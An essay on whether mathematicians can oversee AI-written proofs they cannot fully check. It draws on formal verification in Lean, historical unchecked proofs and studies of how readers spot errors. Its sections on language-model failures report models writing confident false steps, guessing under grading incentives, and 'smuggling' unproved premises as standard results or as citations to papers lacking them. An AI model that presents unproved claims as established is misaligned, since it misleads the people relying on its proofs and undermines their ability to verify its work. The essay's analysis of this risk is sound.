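# Can Mathematicians Supervise AI Proofs They Cannot Check?

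## What it means to check a proof

A mathematical proof derives a statement, the theorem, from things mathematicians already accept, in steps that a competent reader should be able to follow. To check a proof is to go through those steps and decide whether each one holds. This takes a lot of work, and it has become harder to keep up with because language models (AI systems trained to produce text) can now write a research-level proof in under a day. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) warns that if the tools become reasonably good at research, proofs will pile up faster than anyone can verify them. Unverified proofs are already piling up in the Erdős problems database, a website that collects open problems and holds dozens of AI-generated submissions. For a substantial number of them, no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for the proof, and in several cases the submitters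 say they are not qualified to do so themselves.

Mathematicians increasingly have to decide whether to trust proofs they have not checked and perhaps cannot check. Physicists face the same decision about long derivations.

### Written proofs and formal proofs

Journals publish written proofs, which are in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers and leave out the routine steps. About a century ago, David Hilbert gave a much stricter definition of proof. According to *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026), a proof in Hilbert's sense is a list of formal statements in which each entry is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in that form. In practice, a written proof is good evidence that somebody could write out the strict version.

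A formal proof comes close to the strict version. Its author writes it in a computer language, and a program checks every step. Most mathematicians who do this use Lean, which is both a language and a proof checker. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects each logical step. Lean translates everything the user writes into a minimal language for the kernel. According to the guide *What is the kernel?*, this design is meant to make the system more trustworthy. Users also draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts review. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts Mathlib's size at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code.

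People used to write formal proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years. Autoformalisation, in which AI translates written mathematics into formal language, became practical in 2026. Hales reports that Anthropic's project on Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. A person still has to read the formal statement that the code claims to prove and the definitions it relies on. The code also has to pass further tests for gaps and hidden axioms.

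### Why language models write convincing false steps

A language model learns to continue text as its training text would probably continue. Mathematical papers often use phrases like "by a standard argument", so a model can write that phrase where a paper would have it, even when no such argument exists.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical explanation of why models produce false statements. To produce only valid statements, a model would in effect have to tell valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that after the first stage of training, its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at that yes-or-no task. Later training often fails to fix the problem because most tests developers use give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of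 being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Their examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, but a grader who gives no credit for an unfinished proof creates the same incentive to guess.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models including GPT-5.2 wrote proofs containing elementary errors, such as concluding B from "A or B" and A. Yet when the researchers posed such steps as separate questions, the models got them right every time and rated them trivial. A reader therefore can't infer from a model's general competence that each line of its proof is sound.

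Anyone who looks at the line can see a blunder like that. A worse kind is premise smuggling, in which a model presents an unproved claim as background knowledge. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) describe it in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*. In one proof about quantum field theory, Gemini 2.5 Flash asserted that two measures were equivalent, called this "a fundamental result", and deduced the rest correctly. The claim fails in three dimensions, which is what the question was meant to test. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found a smuggled premise in all eight proofs they audited, though the sample was tiny and the model mid-tier. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that expert referees saw something similar in stronger systems. Some AI proofs treated routine parts in meticulous detail but justified the hardest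 step only with "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result.

A false step like this is a subtle error. It reads as routine, and a reader cannot detect it from the proof's style or conclusion.

### A subtle error, worked in full

Suppose f₁, f₂, f₃, … are continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1, which means roughly that their graphs have no jumps. Suppose also that at every point x the values f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x), … approach some number f(x). Mathematicians call f the pointwise limit of the sequence. The claim that a pointwise limit of continuous functions is always continuous is false, but here is a purported proof of it.

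Pick a point a and a tolerance ε > 0. The aim is to find a distance δ > 0 such that f(x) lies within ε of f(a) whenever x lies within δ of a. Because the functions converge, choose n large enough that fₙ is within ε/3 of f, both at x and at a. Because fₙ is continuous, choose δ so that fₙ(x) is within ε/3 of fₙ(a) whenever x is within δ of a. Then

|f(x) − f(a)| ≤ |f(x) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − fₙ(a)| + |fₙ(a) − f(a)| < ε/3 + ε/3 + ε/3 = ε,

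so f is continuous at a.

The inequality is correct and the layout is the one textbooks use, but the step "choose n large enough" contains an error. Pointwise convergence gives a suitable n for each x, but a different x may need a different n. The proof fixes n, uses it to find δ, and then lets x range over every point within δ of a. This requires a single n that works for all of those points, which the assumptions don't guarantee.

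The functions fₙ(x) = xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 show that the gap cannot be repaired. Each function is continuous, but as n grows, xⁿ shrinks to 0 if x is less than 1 and stays at 1 if x = 1. The limit therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, so it is not continuous.

To see where the proof fails on this example, let a = 1 and ε = 0.3, so that each of the three terms must be below 0.1. For x below 1, the first term is xⁿ, so n must be large enough to bring xⁿ under 0.1. That takes n = 22 at x = 0.9, n = 230 at x = 0.99, and n = 2,302 at x = 0.999, and no single n works for every x below 1. The middle term is 1 − xⁿ, which is below 0.1 only if xⁿ is above 0.9, so the proof needs xⁿ to be both below 0.1 and above 0.9.

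If the functions converge uniformly, meaning that one n works for every x at once, the theorem is true and the same three-term argument proves it. A correct proof and a wrong one can thus differ by one adverb in the assumptions, and a reader who looks only for the familiar argument will accept both. Lean makes the difference explicit, because a formal statement has to put "there is an n" either before or after "for every x", and the kernel would reject a step that swapped them without justification. But if someone typed the uniform version into the headline statement by mistake, the kernel would accept a sound proof of a theorem other than the intended one.

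Good mathematicians have had trouble with this. Katz (2021) recounts in *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* that Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 textbook contained a theorem about infinite sums that, to a modern reader, seems to make the false claim. Niels Henrik Abel remarked in 1826 that the theorem "suffers exceptions", and Cauchy published a modified statement only in 1853. Scholars still disagree about what Cauchy meant in 1821, so he may not have made exactly this mistake.

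### Four senses of "cannot check"

People who say that they cannot check a proof may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Mathematicians may be unable to check a proof because they lack the time. Greiffenhagen (2023) conducted 95 interviews for *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, nearly all with journal editors, who put the average refereeing job at eight to ten hours. Some had spent 50 hours on a paper, and one recalled doing nothing else for about six weeks. A specialist who received forty AI proofs could check any one of them but not all forty, a problem that more readers would solve.

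Mathematicians may lack the specialist knowledge to check a proof. A specialist here is someone who does research in the proof's subfield. One of Greiffenhagen's editors guessed that for some papers "maybe five people in the world" could read through all the details. A mathematician from another field could have a free year to read the proof and still get stuck near the start. It helps to find a specialist, or to become one, which is slow.

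A proof may be too long for any one specialist to check in a working lifetime. Specialists then have to divide it among themselves, so nobody vouches for the whole proof, and an error can go unnoticed where two parts meet.

An AI system might also produce only code, with no text that a person can read. The Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times the size of Mathlib, but that theorem also has a written proof, which human referees worked through in the 1990s. Tao thinks an important theorem could soon have a proof that a machine has verified but nobody can explain. He would regard such a proof as incomplete.

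### What a supervisor can still do

A reader who cannot check every step of a proof can spot-check it, but random checks easily miss an error. If one of 200 steps is false and the reader checks 20 at random, the chance of checking the false one is 10%. Referees mostly don't read line by line either, but they do better than this because they don't choose steps at random. Greiffenhagen's interviewees look for the key places. One, who had already thought about the problem and knew where the difficulty had to be, described opening a 70-page paper at page 37. The interviewees also slow down where the writing suddenly turns careless.

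Both habits work less well on AI proofs. It takes a specialist to know where the difficulty lies. The writing is also less of a guide, because hard and easy steps can look the same. Tao points out that authors leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that AI polish can remove these.

A supervisor can also ignore the argument and test the conclusion by working out special cases or checking it numerically. One case can be enough, as xⁿ alone refutes the false theorem above. But the tester has to pick the right case. Someone who tried xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 0.9 would find nothing wrong, because the convergence is uniform there. Numerical tests also can't expose a bad proof of a true statement.

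Another way to check a proof is to get a second opinion from another mathematician or AI system. Journals do this less than outsiders might expect. Mathematics editors usually ask for one report on correctness, because checking a proof is too burdensome to duplicate.

The last option is to have a machine check the proof. A person then has to read only the statement of the main theorem and the definitions it uses. These are much shorter than the proof, but the reader still has to know the subject.

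### What an approval is worth

Suppose a reader does all this and approves the proof. How confident should anyone else be? The answer depends on the reader's reliability and also on how many of the proofs that reach the reader are any good. Let p be the share of correct proofs among those submitted, s the chance that the reader accepts a correct one, and f the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong proofs that the reader passes as right. Then

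P(correct | accepted) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The top line counts correct proofs that the reader accepts, and the bottom line counts everything the reader accepts.

A reader with s = 0.95 and f = 0.2 approves 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 proofs are correct, this reader approves 475 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, so an approved proof has an 83% chance of being correct. If only a tenth are correct, the reader approves 95 correct proofs and 180 wrong ones, and the chance falls to 35%. The reader is just as careful as before, but there are now so many wrong proofs that the fifth the reader wrongly approves outnumber the approved correct ones.

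| Share of correct proofs (p) | Confidence after approval, f = 0.2 | Confidence after approval, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 16% |

An approval multiplies the odds that a proof is right by s/f, here 4.75, whatever the starting odds. Even odds become 4.75 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become roughly 1 to 2. To reach 95% confidence from starting odds of 1 to 9, the reader would have to approve no more than about one wrong proof in 180.

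Greiffenhagen found that referees read work less closely when its authors have a good record. This makes some sense because p is high for such authors, though it can look like snobbery. For a language model, p can vary enormously with the difficulty of the problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) includes a test set of 16 AI proofs that experts had refereed, of which 3 were correct. The set was chosen to test automatic checkers, so it is no guide to AI proofs in general, but with that mix, a proof approved by the same reader would have about a 52% chance of being correct.

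A second reader can help a lot. If two readers with these rates both accept a proof, and their mistakes are independent, confidence at p = 0.1 rises from 35% to about 71%. But independence is a strong assumption, since two analysts who both skim the ε/3 argument because they have seen it many times will miss the same step. If the two readers always err together, the second approval adds nothing.

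The value of f depends on both the reader and what the wrong proofs look like. Someone who catches four out of five flawed human papers may do worse on AI proofs that lack the usual signs of error.

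## Human proofs that specialists could not fully check

Long before language models could write proofs, mathematicians relied on some that nobody had fully checked. Some were too long, or depended on too much computation, for one person to check. Others were short enough to read, but everyone assumed somebody else had read them carefully.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Hales (2024) explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the argument first reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its close neighbours. Any counterexample would then have to match one of a finite list of networks of points and lines, which a computer generates. Other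 programs show that no real arrangement of balls fits any network on the list.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees, while most journals use one to three. The submission had 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of code and data, far too much to read. The referees ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step and studied the assumptions behind the programs. According to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

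In 2002 Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the panel, reported that the referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct. They had found no errors but had not checked every line of code. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the proof because they had "run out of energy". The proof appeared in full only in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The editors announced a policy that in such cases referees might not check the computer part of a proof line by line, but would examine how the authors had guarded against error.

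For most purposes 99% certainty is excellent, but doubts accumulate when mathematicians build on each other's theorems. If a later proof uses 50 results, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 60%. The 99% figure was also partly a guess about code the referees had not read, based on the parts they had.

Hales decided to do without referees and in 2003 announced a project to write a formal proof. An international team finished it in 2014 using two older proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, though one set of inequalities takes about 5,000 processor hours.

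*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team corrected hundreds of small errors during the project. The most significant error was in the most technically difficult estimate of the original proof, and it was fixable. The referees had therefore been right about the theorem but had missed a real mistake in the proof.

Nobody has yet formally verified the 1998 text. During the project, Hales rebuilt the argument around a way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007, so the computer check covered a different proof of the same theorem. The team used Isabelle to show that the list of networks was complete and HOL Light for the rest. They translated the statement about the list from one system to the other by hand, and Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

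### Voevodsky's errors

The Kepler referees knew what they had not checked, but readers of Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading algebraic geometer, mostly did not. In the lecture *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) described two errors in his own published work and how long they had lasted.

One error was in a paper Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. It was the basis for his and two colleagues' approach to motivic cohomology, a theory about shapes that polynomial equations define. From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the material while the eminent mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be salvaged as stated. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, and published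 a corrected argument in 2006.

Nobody had noticed the error, probably because the conclusions people drew from the faulty lemma also followed from the weaker, correct one. Mathematicians often gain confidence in a result by using it without running into problems, but using this lemma would not have led them to a contradiction.

The other error was in a 1989 paper with Michael Kapranov. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the paper's main result was false. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky believed the result until autumn 2013. Simpson could not identify the wrong step in their paper, so outsiders could not tell which side was mistaken. Both authors also had strong reputations. Other researchers avoided the result, but none challenged it publicly.

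Voevodsky attributed this to how mathematicians check proofs, not to bad luck. He said a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. The resemblance makes an error subtle in the sense of the ε/3 example. Trust makes the problem worse, because readers who check less carefully will accept more of the wrong proofs.

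Nautilus, a science magazine, counts two errors in about 60 of Voevodsky's papers. Someone who accepted all 60 unread would have been right about 97% of the time, as far as anyone knows, and would have had little reason to read more closely. But their approval would have been no evidence that a paper was correct, because they would have approved the flawed papers too. Voevodsky switched to working with a proof assistant, a program like Lean, and said that he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes.

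### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians describe symmetry with structures called groups. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The classification theorem is the result that every finite simple group either belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions.

According to Lipton (2018), in *A Dumb Group Theory Question*, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was announced in 1983 amid articles that ran to tens of thousands of journal pages. Solomon, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, says that the proof was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited work that never appeared in print. Solomon and several colleagues set out in 1982 to write the whole argument down in one place. By 2018 they had published seven of twelve planned volumes.

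One of the last pieces concerned the "quasithin" groups. Michael Aschbacher, a leader of the classification, recounts in *Quasithin Groups* that Geoff Mason announced a solution in about 1980 but never published it. A few people received a large manuscript slowly, section by section, and it took years for anyone to realise that it was incomplete. Aschbacher had meanwhile written a treatment that began where the manuscript ended and assumed its results. He admitted that he had read the manuscript only superficially. He and Stephen Smith eventually did the whole case themselves, in two volumes totalling more than 1,200 pages that came out in 2004.

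For over twenty years, mathematicians relied heavily on a theorem whose proof had a serious gap. In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that almost none of the major problems in finite group theory from before 1980 were still open. He added that only the quasithin gap had caused serious difficulty, and that specialists had quickly closed most of the others.

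That record could count for or against trusting long proofs. Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, says that nobody can write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such a "proof" is really a proof. At one mistake per thousand pages, a proof of 20,000 pages would contain about twenty. A reader who trusts it is assuming that the mistakes can be fixed. The group theorists were right to assume this, though it took an unusually determined pair of specialists to show it. According to the company Axiom Math, a program did not check a complete formal version until 2026.

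### Scholze's request

On 5 December 2020, Peter Scholze publicly challenged mathematicians to use a computer to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about "liquid vector spaces", objects from a new theory they were developing. Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem to date but was not entirely sure of the proof.

Johan Commelin, who was interested in formalising the proof, had asked Scholze to say publicly that the work mattered. He feared spending two years on it only to hear "we already knew this, Peter proved it". His fear helps explain Voevodsky's observation, because checking a famous mathematician's argument takes years, and if the argument is right, the checker gets little credit for confirming what everyone already believed. Scholze's statement made the job worth doing. A Lean proof of the full theorem was ready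 on 14 July 2022 (Commelin 2022), about nineteen months after the challenge.

The statement itself was hard to read. Scholze states the theorem in a few lines in *Liquid tensor experiment*, then apologises for how long it will take to explain the terms. Anyone relying on the Lean proof would have to understand those terms or trust the people who had put them into code.

### Do people have to be able to survey a proof?

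Philosophers had taken up these questions in the 1970s, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof of this four-colour theorem has more than a thousand cases, too many to work through in practice without a computer. Appel recalled that an early talk about the proof split the audience by age. People over 40 could not believe that a computer proof was correct, while people under 40 could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

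In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, people can survey it, and someone could in principle formalise it.
2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because no one could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
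3. Confidence in a computer depends on empirical facts about the machine, so relying on its output brings a kind of experiment into mathematics.
4. Mathematicians who accept the theorem therefore know it partly from experience, and they have given up the traditional idea of proof.

Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that when a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller cannot follow, it does not become a proof in some new sense, and the same holds when a computer writes one that nobody can follow. There may be good reasons to worry that the computer's proof contains a mistake, but those worries are about its correctness, not about what "proof" means.

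Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker disputed the third premise instead. They accepted that running a program is partly empirical, but said that calculating by hand is too, so computers had introduced nothing new. The classification supports their reply more strongly than the four-colour theorem does. People wrote the classification's tens of thousands of pages, and a group theorist who uses it relies on facts about other people, such as whether anyone had finished reading Mason's manuscript. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, but added that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's.

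These replies seem right about certainty, but they do not fully refute Tymoczko's first premise. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" in different senses, which they separate using a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps together prove the theorem. The Kepler referees understood the strategy but could not check all the steps, and a machine check makes up for that. It does not provide global surveyability, so with a proof that exists only as millions of lines of Lean, a program may be able to check every step while nobody sees why the theorem is true.

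### Belief as a social process

In the late 1970s, three computer scientists, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, made a different argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They observed that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, refereed it, discussed it, put it in their own words, generalised it, used it and connected it with other theorems, not because anyone has translated the proof into formal logic. All of this depends on people wanting to do it. Nobody would want to read or discuss a long, shapeless proof that one particular program works, so they concluded that such proofs would not make anyone much more confident in software. They thought a computer would not help, and imagined a programmer who comes back after several hours to find the word "VERIFIED" followed by a 20,000-line proof. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) have since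 turned the argument against AI proofs in *The Industrialization of Noise*.

This is a convincing description of how mathematicians form beliefs, but a weaker reason to trust those beliefs. Voevodsky's lemma was wrong even though it had been through much of the process, including seminars and years of use. DeMillo and colleagues themselves note that Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years. They also describe a later case in which an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs. Each group had a strong reason to find the other's mistake, but neither could. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group sided with the Americans.

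The better reply is that formal proof mostly moves the social process from the proof to the program that checks it. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines long, and Hales and colleagues say that experts have examined it closely and formally verified it. Mathematicians can read, discuss and look for flaws in this one short program, then rely on it for thousands of proofs that nobody will read. DeMillo and colleagues were right that few people would read a 20,000-line proof, but mathematicians don't all need to read it if enough people have studied the program that checks it. They still need to read the statement being proved. The word "VERIFIED" also doesn't help a mathematician who wants to generalise the proof or borrow an idea from it.

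### Knowing on someone else's word

Most mathematicians who rely on a checked theorem did not check it themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a person can know a result on someone else's word. Suppose Alice has worked through a proof and has good reasons to believe the theorem. Bob cannot follow the proof but has good reasons to believe that Alice checked it properly. Then Bob also has good reasons to believe the theorem, even though he cannot state hers.

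It is hard to accept that Bob must have Alice's reasons himself to know a theorem. Practically nobody would then know the classification theorem, not even most of its contributors, and few mathematicians would know all the results they cite in their own papers.

A chain of trust has to start with somebody who has checked the proof. Bob may trust Alice because she trusts Carol, who assumed that the referee had checked the proof, while the referee trusted the author. Everyone in the chain can be honest and reasonable without anyone having checked the crucial step. Something like this seems to have happened with Voevodsky's lemma.

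This does not refute Hardwig, because Bob can ask Alice what she did. The Kepler panel set a good example by saying how confident its members were, which parts they had examined and why they could not go further. Readers could decide what to make of that, and they learned much more than they would have from a simple "accepted".

### What changes without a human author

Tymoczko's premises concern only the proof and the people who try to read it, so they apply in the same way whoever or whatever wrote the proof, and so does Teller's reply. If a language model produces a two-page proof and a specialist follows every line, neither philosopher gives any reason to treat it differently from a colleague's.

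The social process depends a little more on the author. Mathematicians can read, generalise and use a proof whose author is long dead, but discussing it works better when the author takes part. Voevodsky found his own mistake while explaining the argument to someone checking it. People can also question a language model, but it may support a false step with another that sounds just as good, which gives them more text to check.

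Trust in someone's word depends mostly on the author. Bob needs Alice to be honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of her competence. Her reputation gives him some evidence that she is, and the risk of losing it gives her a reason to check her work before she publishes. Scholze went further and said publicly that he had doubts about an important theorem of his own, which is one of the most useful things an author can tell readers. A language model has no career to protect. The person or company that publishes its proof may have a reputation to protect, but someone who posts an AI proof without understanding it can vouch only for its source.

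Still, reputation did not always help. It protected the paper by Voevodsky and Kapranov from an open challenge for fifteen years, and it nearly discouraged Commelin from checking Scholze's work. Mathematicians need not feel awkward about doubting a language model. Its reliability is also easier to measure than a person's, since researchers can give it hundreds of problems and count how many of its proofs are right, but the count requires readers who can tell which proofs are right.

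## How well mathematicians and students spot errors in proofs

Voevodsky's lemma shows that specialists can miss an error for years, but not how often they miss one. Researchers in mathematics education have studied this on a small scale by giving readers arguments with known flaws and counting how many they miss. They call reading a purported proof to decide whether it is valid "proof validation", and they study it mostly because they want students to learn the skill. Their test proofs are far shorter and easier than research papers, so the results are close to a best case for the reader.

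### Students judging other students' proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. The students judged four attempts to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Students from an earlier year had written all four on a take-home test, and only one is a proof.

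The correct argument supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that n is either 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, and squares both. The results are 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, so n² isn't a multiple of 3 either. The other arguments go wrong in different ways:

- A muddled argument splits into odd and even cases for no good reason and uses the letter n for two different numbers.
- An argument with a missing step goes from n·n = 3x straight to "3 divides n", which is the whole difficulty of the theorem.
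- A backwards argument supposes that n² is a multiple of 3, then writes n = 3m, which is what it was meant to prove. All it shows is the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n².

On first reading, 15 of the 32 verdicts were correct, 8 were wrong, and in 9 cases the student was unsure. The interviewer, who also taught the course, then asked questions, encouraged the students to keep thinking, and had them reread all four arguments together. By the end, 26 of the 32 verdicts (81%) were correct.

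That improvement is a little less impressive than it looks. The students had to choose by the end, which eliminated the nine "unsure" verdicts, but wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six. In all six, a student accepted a flawed argument, so even after about an hour of prompting, the students accepted a quarter of the flawed arguments they saw.

The backwards argument fooled the most students at first. Four of the eight called it a proof, and one said she could "see it better than the rest". The students mostly checked calculations line by line, and its calculations are correct. The only two students who recognised that it proved the converse were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start of the interview. Trying to prove a result before reading someone else's proof may therefore help. It can also mislead, because one of the two wrongly thought the muddled argument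 contained her own early false start.

Students can also reject a flawed proof for invalid reasons. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which thirteen mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of the six had a legitimate mathematical reason.

### Mathematicians on the same arguments

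Weber gave the same four arguments to eight research-active mathematicians, none of them specialists in number theory, and asked them to think aloud. He then gave them up to four harder arguments of the kind a mathematician might send to an expository journal. *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) compared 12 mathematicians with 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University in England. The participants read Selden and Selden's four arguments, one of Weber's harder arguments (about prime numbers), and a new argument about an integral.

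The table gives the number of readers who accepted each argument. For Selden and Selden's students it uses the final verdicts.

| Argument | Students (Selden and Selden) | Undergraduates (Inglis and Alcock) | Mathematicians (Weber) | Mathematicians (Inglis and Alcock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 8 of 8 | 11 of 18 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Muddled | 3 of 8 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
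| Missing step | 2 of 8 | 4 of 18 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 12 |
| Backwards | 1 of 8 | 11 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Primes (flawed) | not used | 8 of 18 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Integral of 1/x | not used | 11 of 18 | not used | 6 of 12 |

Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes: the muddled one, the backwards one and the one about primes. The Loughborough undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54 cases (52%). The two groups of mathematicians accepted them in none of 60 cases.

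At Loughborough, however, 61% of the undergraduates and 58% of the mathematicians accepted the correct proof. So the mathematicians' advantage was almost entirely in rejecting bad arguments. By the approval formula, an undergraduate's approval would multiply the odds that an argument is right by only about 1.2, which makes it very weak evidence. The mathematicians did not do better by taking longer, since total reading time did not differ significantly between the groups.

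The zero out of 60 comes from 20 people judging the same three arguments, so it is good evidence of near-perfect reliability in spotting those three mistakes but little evidence about others.

### A flawed proof about primes

The argument about primes is the most useful of the three, because most of it is correct and its mistake is a single line. Weber wrote it as a decoy. It concerns primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, and claims to prove that there are infinitely many of them. In slightly different words, it runs:

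1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes.
2. List them as p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
3. Let a = p₁p₂⋯pₙ + 4.
4. Then a leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
5. Any number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1.
6. Each prime on the list divides p₁p₂⋯pₙ but does not divide 4.
7. So no prime on the list divides a.
8. So a leaves remainder 1, yet has no prime factor that leaves remainder 1.
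9. This is a contradiction.

Line 5 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. Similarly, 21 leaves remainder 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. The product of two numbers that each leave remainder 3 always leaves remainder 1, so a number that leaves remainder 1 need not have a prime factor that does.

Anyone who tries the construction on a small case will see the problem. If 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 5 + 4 = 9, which is the counterexample. If the list were 5 and 13, a would be 69 = 3 × 23, and both factors leave remainder 3.

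Eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted this proof. The error is easy to miss because line 5 sounds like the familiar fact that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The proof also reads almost the same as a correct proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3, but the argument does not work for remainder 1. The correct proof lists the primes that leave remainder 3 as q₁, …, qₙ and considers 4q₁q₂⋯qₙ − 1, which also leaves remainder 3. Numbers that leave remainder 1 can only multiply to give another number that leaves remainder 1, so 4q₁q₂⋯qₙ − 1 must have a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, and that factor cannot be on the list.

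The theorem in Weber's decoy is true, so testing it on examples would not have exposed the mistake in the proof. A correct proof needs a different construction.

### What the eye tracker recorded

Inglis and Alcock recorded where participants looked, using infrared cameras hidden in the screen. People can describe their own reading inaccurately, and thinking aloud may change how they read, so the recordings were a useful check on the interview studies.

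The undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, and the mathematicians spent 45%. Both groups looked at formulae for about the same time (370 seconds for the undergraduates and 349 seconds for the mathematicians), but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which usually show how a proof's steps fit together.

The mathematicians also moved between lines more often, about 79 times per proof compared with 53 for the undergraduates. Nearly all the extra movement was back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians were looking for warrants. A warrant is the reason a line follows from what came before, and authors often leave it out. To check a step, a reader has to notice that it needs a warrant, work out which one the author had in mind, and decide whether it is true.

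To test this explanation, they marked which steps in the proof about primes needed a warrant. Then they counted how often a reader looked at a line, went back to the line above and returned. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times on average where a warrant was needed than where one was not, and the undergraduates 5.0 more times.

This fits the explanation but supports it only fairly weakly, and the evidence that the mathematicians looked back more is better than the evidence about why. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). If the counts are totals, as they appear to be, someone who looked back more often throughout the proof would also show a larger gap, because six of the steps needed a warrant and only two did not. Eye tracking also cannot show what a reader was thinking.

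### When mathematicians disagree

The mathematicians were unanimous about the clear mistakes but split on everything else. Five of the twelve at Loughborough rejected the correct proof, and one of Weber's eight did too, because of its awkward opening lines. At least some of these verdicts were about presentation. One Loughborough mathematician complained that the proof had most of the ingredients but not in the right order.

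Weber's eight mathematicians disagreed about the argument with the missing step. All of them noticed that the gap can be filled by the standard theorem that if a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors, but they struggled to decide whether a student could use it without saying so. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said that it depended on what the class had already proved. At Loughborough, a larger share of mathematicians than undergraduates accepted the argument (5 of 12 against 4 of 18), but the difference was not significant. Knowing more can make readers more lenient because they can supply the missing reason themselves, and they may then be approving a better proof than the one on the page.

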